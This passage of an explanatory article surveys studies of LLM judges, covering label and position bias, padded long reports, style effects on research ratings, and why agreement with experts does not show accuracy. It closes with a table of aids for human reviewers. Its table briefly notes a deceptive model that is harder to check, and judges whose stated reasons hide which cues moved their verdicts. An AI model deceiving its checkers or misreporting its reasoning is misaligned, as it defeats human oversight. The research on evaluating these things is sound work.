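The date can be relevant, because a scientific answer from 1950 may be out of date. That reason is less convincing for short stories, where the "2025" label still moved GPT-4o's choices by 16 points.

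*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with six judges and more kinds of label. The largest shift was 74 points, when Qwen3 judged stories labelled as written by "educated" and "uneducated" authors. Labels for gender and ethnicity had little effect.

Some judges did mention the labels. On factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons, the author's education in 76%, and ethnicity in 46%, although the ethnicity label moved its choices by only 3 points. A manager who read the reasons could therefore miss a label that changed the verdict or worry about one that had little effect.

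In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, swapping the "human" and "AI" labels shifted people's choices about twice as much as it shifted GPT-4o's choices about stories, though the people and the model judged different texts. Removing the labels before judging prevents this effect in both people and models.

### Judges of long reports

Most tests of LLM judges use outputs of a few hundred tokens. When the output is a long report, a judge also has to check whether the report's sections agree with each other.

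Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, collected outputs that averaged about 9,250 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys and medical reviews. They compared the verdicts of eight LLM judges with those of human experts. Some judges also received a rubric (a list of criteria), reference material such as a correct answer or an expert's report, or both. Averaged over the tasks that all four versions share, the results were:

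| What the judge received | Verdicts that matched the experts' |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | 52.6% |
| Rubric | 55.4% |
| Reference material | 58.7% |
| Both | 57.9% |

The best judge, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 67.4%. The researchers compare these figures with 50% for random guessing, which makes the judges look slightly worse than they were because refusals and inputs that were too long counted as mistakes. On several tasks, a judge scored each report separately, and equal scores also counted as a mistake if the experts preferred one report.

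Reference material helped most when it settled the question. Judges deciding whether a long chain of reasoning had reached the correct answer were right 55% of the time without a reference and 82% of the time with one. Rubrics raised judges' accuracy from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports but lowered it on medical reviews.

One case resembles the padded peer reviews. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, but only a few sentences addressed the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, and the human score was 5.87.

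Some verdicts also depended on which output came first. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of two medical reviews, GPT-5.2's second verdict contradicted its first on 55.6% of pairs, and Kimi K2.6's did on 23.3%. A company can detect this by running every comparison in both orders, at twice the cost.

### Complex abstracts and research ratings

Deleting a label is easy, but a judge can also respond to the style of the text. In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) studied 99,277 articles that British universities had submitted to a national assessment of research quality. ChatGPT models rated each article from its title and abstract.

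In many fields, ChatGPT's ratings of articles rose more with the length and complexity of the abstract than experts' ratings did. For 500 clinical medicine articles, words per sentence correlated at 0.31 with ChatGPT's ratings and at 0.15 with a human expert's.

The study doesn't show that long sentences caused the higher ratings, since complicated research may need them. The comparison is also biased towards finding a stronger link for ChatGPT. Its ratings were averaged over several models and, in most cases, repeated requests, which reduces random error, while the expert ratings in the 500-article samples were one author's estimates. Random error weakens correlations, so part of the gap could appear even if ChatGPT and the experts relied on style equally. An experiment that rewrote the same abstracts in simpler sentences would test whether sentence length affects the ratings.

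### Why agreement is not accuracy

Developers usually defend an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people. Han and colleagues had two experts rate each of 45 AI-written reports, then compared the experts' ratings with those of five LLM judges while adding to the judges' instructions step by step.

| Judge's instructions | Correlation with experts | Agreement on which report is better |
|---|---|---|
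| Rate overall quality | 0.63 | 68% |
| Add broad dimensions of quality | 0.66 | 77% |
| Add detailed rubric items | 0.64 | 76% |
| Add expert guidance for each task | 0.73 | 84% |
| Experts compared with each other | 0.81 | 79% |

The detailed rubric didn't help. It listed general things to look for, while the guidance listed what a good report on that subject should contain. The guidance is the same sort of list as the manager's four questions, and it supplies knowledge the judge may lack.

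With guidance, the judges agreed with experts almost as much as the experts agreed with each other. With only 45 reports, a correlation of 0.81 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.89, so the gap between 0.73 and 0.81 could be chance. The automated evaluation cost $0.50 to $1 per report, not counting the time experts spent writing the guidance.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the judge was accurate, because it may make the same mistakes as the experts. Suppose that both respond to a report's quality and to its length, that length is unrelated to quality, and that their remaining errors are independent. Then the correlation between their ratings is

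$$r = a_E a_J + b_E b_J$$

Here $a_E$ and $a_J$ are the correlations of the expert's and the judge's ratings with quality, and $b_E$ and $b_J$ are their correlations with length. If both ignore length and correlate with quality at 0.9, they agree at 0.81. If both correlate with quality at only 0.4 and with length at about 0.81, they also agree at 0.81 (0.16 + 0.65). Nobody could tell from the ratings alone which case holds. The same is true of agreement between two experts.

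*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured where people and six LLM judges differ. People favoured longer answers more than the judges did, while the judges gave more credit for bold text in answers from Chatbot Arena. This comparison wouldn't reveal a cue that people and judges favour equally. The researchers also note that removing a feature both value could make a judge agree less with people. A developer who tunes a judge only for agreement therefore has a reason to keep a shared bias.

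Testing judges on answers known to be true or false avoids this problem, but only if the true and false answers look alike. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as length and number of negative words. It correctly classified 68.9% of the answers in TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, without seeing the questions. In another test, HaluEval QA, false answers averaged 11.2 words and true ones 2.3, so a judge could score very well just by rejecting the longer answer.

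### Which aids help people find errors

| Aid | Information from outside the output | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | The reviewer's own knowledge | Less overreliance in one trial; forcing designs failed in another |
| AI critique | What the critic knows about likely faults | More comprehensive critiques than people wrote alone, with some false problems |
| Other models' ratings and a benchmark figure | Yes | Better diagnostic reasoning when some advice was wrong |
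| Solutions trained to be checkable | No | Better checking of a helpful model, worse checking of a deceptive one |
| Explanation without sources | No | Faster verdicts, but people accepted more of the AI's errors |
| Uncalibrated stated confidence | No | More overconfidence and no reliable gain in accuracy |
| LLM judge | Only if someone supplies it | Cheap ratings that partly agree with experts' |

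Critiques and second opinions have the strongest evidence behind them, though it comes from code review and medical diagnosis. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer is worth trying when the reviewer knows enough to form her own. Explanations and stated confidence can make her faster or more certain without helping her find errors. An LLM judge can sort a large number of reports, but a reviewer still needs to check the claim on which a decision depends, even when the judge approves the report.
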